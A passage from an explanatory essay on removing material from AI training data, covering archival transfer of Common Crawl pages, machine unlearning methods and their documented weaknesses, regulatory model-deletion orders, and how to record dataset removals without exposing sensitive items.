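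That argument is strong for a local paper that has folded and weak for the *New York Times*, which keeps its own archive and sells access to it. Common Crawl also captures only some of any newspaper's pages, without their photographs. More importantly, historians need the pages to survive but don't need them to be free to download in bulk. Archivists would first consider transfer: Common Crawl could give a library the publishers' pages from past crawls, to hold under restricted access, and then remove them from the public files. The publishers would have to agree, because Digital Content Next objects to keeping the content as well as sharing it. Publishers might prefer this to years of argument over an index, and Common Crawl would no longer decide alone what the public record needs.

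### Models that have already trained on the material

Deleting a page from every corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it. The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the page. Unlearning instead alters the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the page. Suppose a training method A turns a dataset D into a model, and F is the part of D to forget. Unlearning succeeds perfectly if its result cannot be told apart from A(D without F). Researchers usually relax this slightly and require that, for every set S of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in S is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small δ, and vice versa. When ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities are equal for every S.

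Developers can make later removal easier by splitting the data before training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, divided a dataset into shards, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' predictions. To remove one document, a developer retrains only the model that saw it. With 20 shards, that takes about 5% of the computation of full retraining. But 20 documents scattered at random would fall in an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13, different shards, and retraining those models takes about 64%. A model trained on a twentieth of the text is also much weaker than one trained on all of it, so the method suits small classifiers better than language models. FlexOlmo, the Allen Institute's modular model, applies a similar idea to whole sources.

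Approximate methods change the finished model directly. One common method reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text to make the model worse at predicting it, and continues normal training on other text to limit the damage to the model's other abilities. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used a different kind of extra training to make Meta's Llama 2 7B largely lose its ability to write about the Harry Potter books. This extra training took about one hour on a graphics processor, compared with 184,000 hours for the original training.

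Later tests found that such methods often hide knowledge instead of removing it.

| Test | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), *MUSE* | Applied eight methods to models that had trained on news articles or Harry Potter books | Most reduced recitation and knowledge to some degree, but only one avoided serious leaks about which text had been in the training data |
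| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* | Stored unlearned models at lower numerical precision, a routine way to save memory | Methods that also protected general ability kept 21% of the "forgotten" knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits |
| Deeb and Roger (2024), *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* | Retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about unrelated ones | The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy |

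The second result occurs because unlearning changes each parameter only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. At lower precision, many parameters therefore round to the same value as they would have before the unlearning. The third test is the most damaging for open models. Its questions covered facts that the researchers had left out of the retraining and that nobody could infer from the facts they included, so the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. Shi and colleagues also found that the methods often made the models less useful in general and coped badly with large or repeated requests, which the publisher of a popular model would receive.

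Newer methods make removed material harder to recover but need more computing. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the unlearned version, so that it learned the visible behaviour and little of what remained hidden. On small models and artificial tasks, this resisted recovery about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. A developer who needs that much computing might reasonably retrain instead. Filtering the data before training takes far less computing, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also resisted extra training.

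Unlearning that only suppresses a person's private details may still be enough in practice when a company runs its model only on its own computers, because the company controls the model's numerical precision and can stop outsiders from retraining it. It would not be enough for a model that anyone can download.

Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the photographs of users who had closed their accounts, as well as the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders avoid the problem of partial forgetting, but they concerned specialised products. Deleting a general language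 model would also take it away from millions of people who had no part in the offence. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* nevertheless asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles.

In its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, announced in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two shadow libraries, and copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. The terms follow the judge's earlier ruling that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library from pirated copies was unlawful. The settlement does not cover Anthropic's copy of Books3, because the certified class of authors was limited to the two shadow libraries.

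In archival terms, the authors who sued obtained destruction of the accession and payment for its use, but the models retained what they had learned from it. That is probably the most private litigants can expect while retraining is so expensive and unlearning so unreliable. A developer could have avoided the need for destruction by excluding the shadow libraries from the start.

### Recording a removal without advertising it

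The Society of American Archivists wants removals to be transparent, but it also tells archivists to destroy the inventories that readers use. An archive can do both with paper records, because it can announce that it destroyed a box of medical files without listing the patients. With a dataset, the old version stays in circulation, and anyone who has it can compare it with the new one to see exactly what the makers removed. A careful clean-up of LAION-5B could have given them a list of 2,236 web addresses to look up.

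LAION removed tens of millions of harmless links along with the illegal ones, so that comparing the old and new versions of the dataset would not single out the illegal links. If it removed 30 million, someone opening removed links at random would need about 13,000 attempts to find an illegal one. Losing the harmless links barely affects a dataset of this size. The method would work badly for a small collection, whose makers could not spare enough ordinary items to hide the illegal ones.

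A less obvious risk is that publishing the fingerprints of removed items, so that other holders can delete them, can reveal what was removed. Although a fingerprint can't be turned back into text, anyone can compute the fingerprint of a guess and look for a match. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics processor can fingerprint all of them in seconds. A keyed fingerprint prevents this because computing it requires a secret key as well as the text. Other holders must then send their own items for checking, or the team must share the key with holders it trusts.

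How much to disclose about a removal should depend on who could be hurt. If a newspaper asks to leave Common Crawl, a public note with its name and the date harms nobody, and a search result that read "removed at the owner's request" would be clearer than "no captures". If the removed item is a 1961 letter about a hospital stay, even a note of its date and subject might lead someone with the old corpus straight to it.

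| Who can see it | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Number of documents removed in the past quarter, with general reasons and the name of the body that decided |
| Registered holders of the corpus | A program that deletes the listed items from their copies, with keyed fingerprints and some harmless items mixed in |
| An outside auditor | The individual decisions, with enough evidence to judge whether the team applied its policy fairly |
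| The curators | The original request and the provenance record, under the access rules that apply to any closed file |

Removing documents in quarterly batches makes it harder to tell which ones were sensitive, but it can leave a sensitive page online for up to three months. Curators therefore need to remove urgent cases immediately, together with harmless pages to disguise them. After reporting illegal images, they should not keep the images or a working list of their addresses. The authorised child-protection bodies already hold the fingerprints. The team must also keep its own list of removed items and check every later release against it. Otherwise the next crawl could bring back the letter from the family-history forum, and the sister's children would have to ask again.
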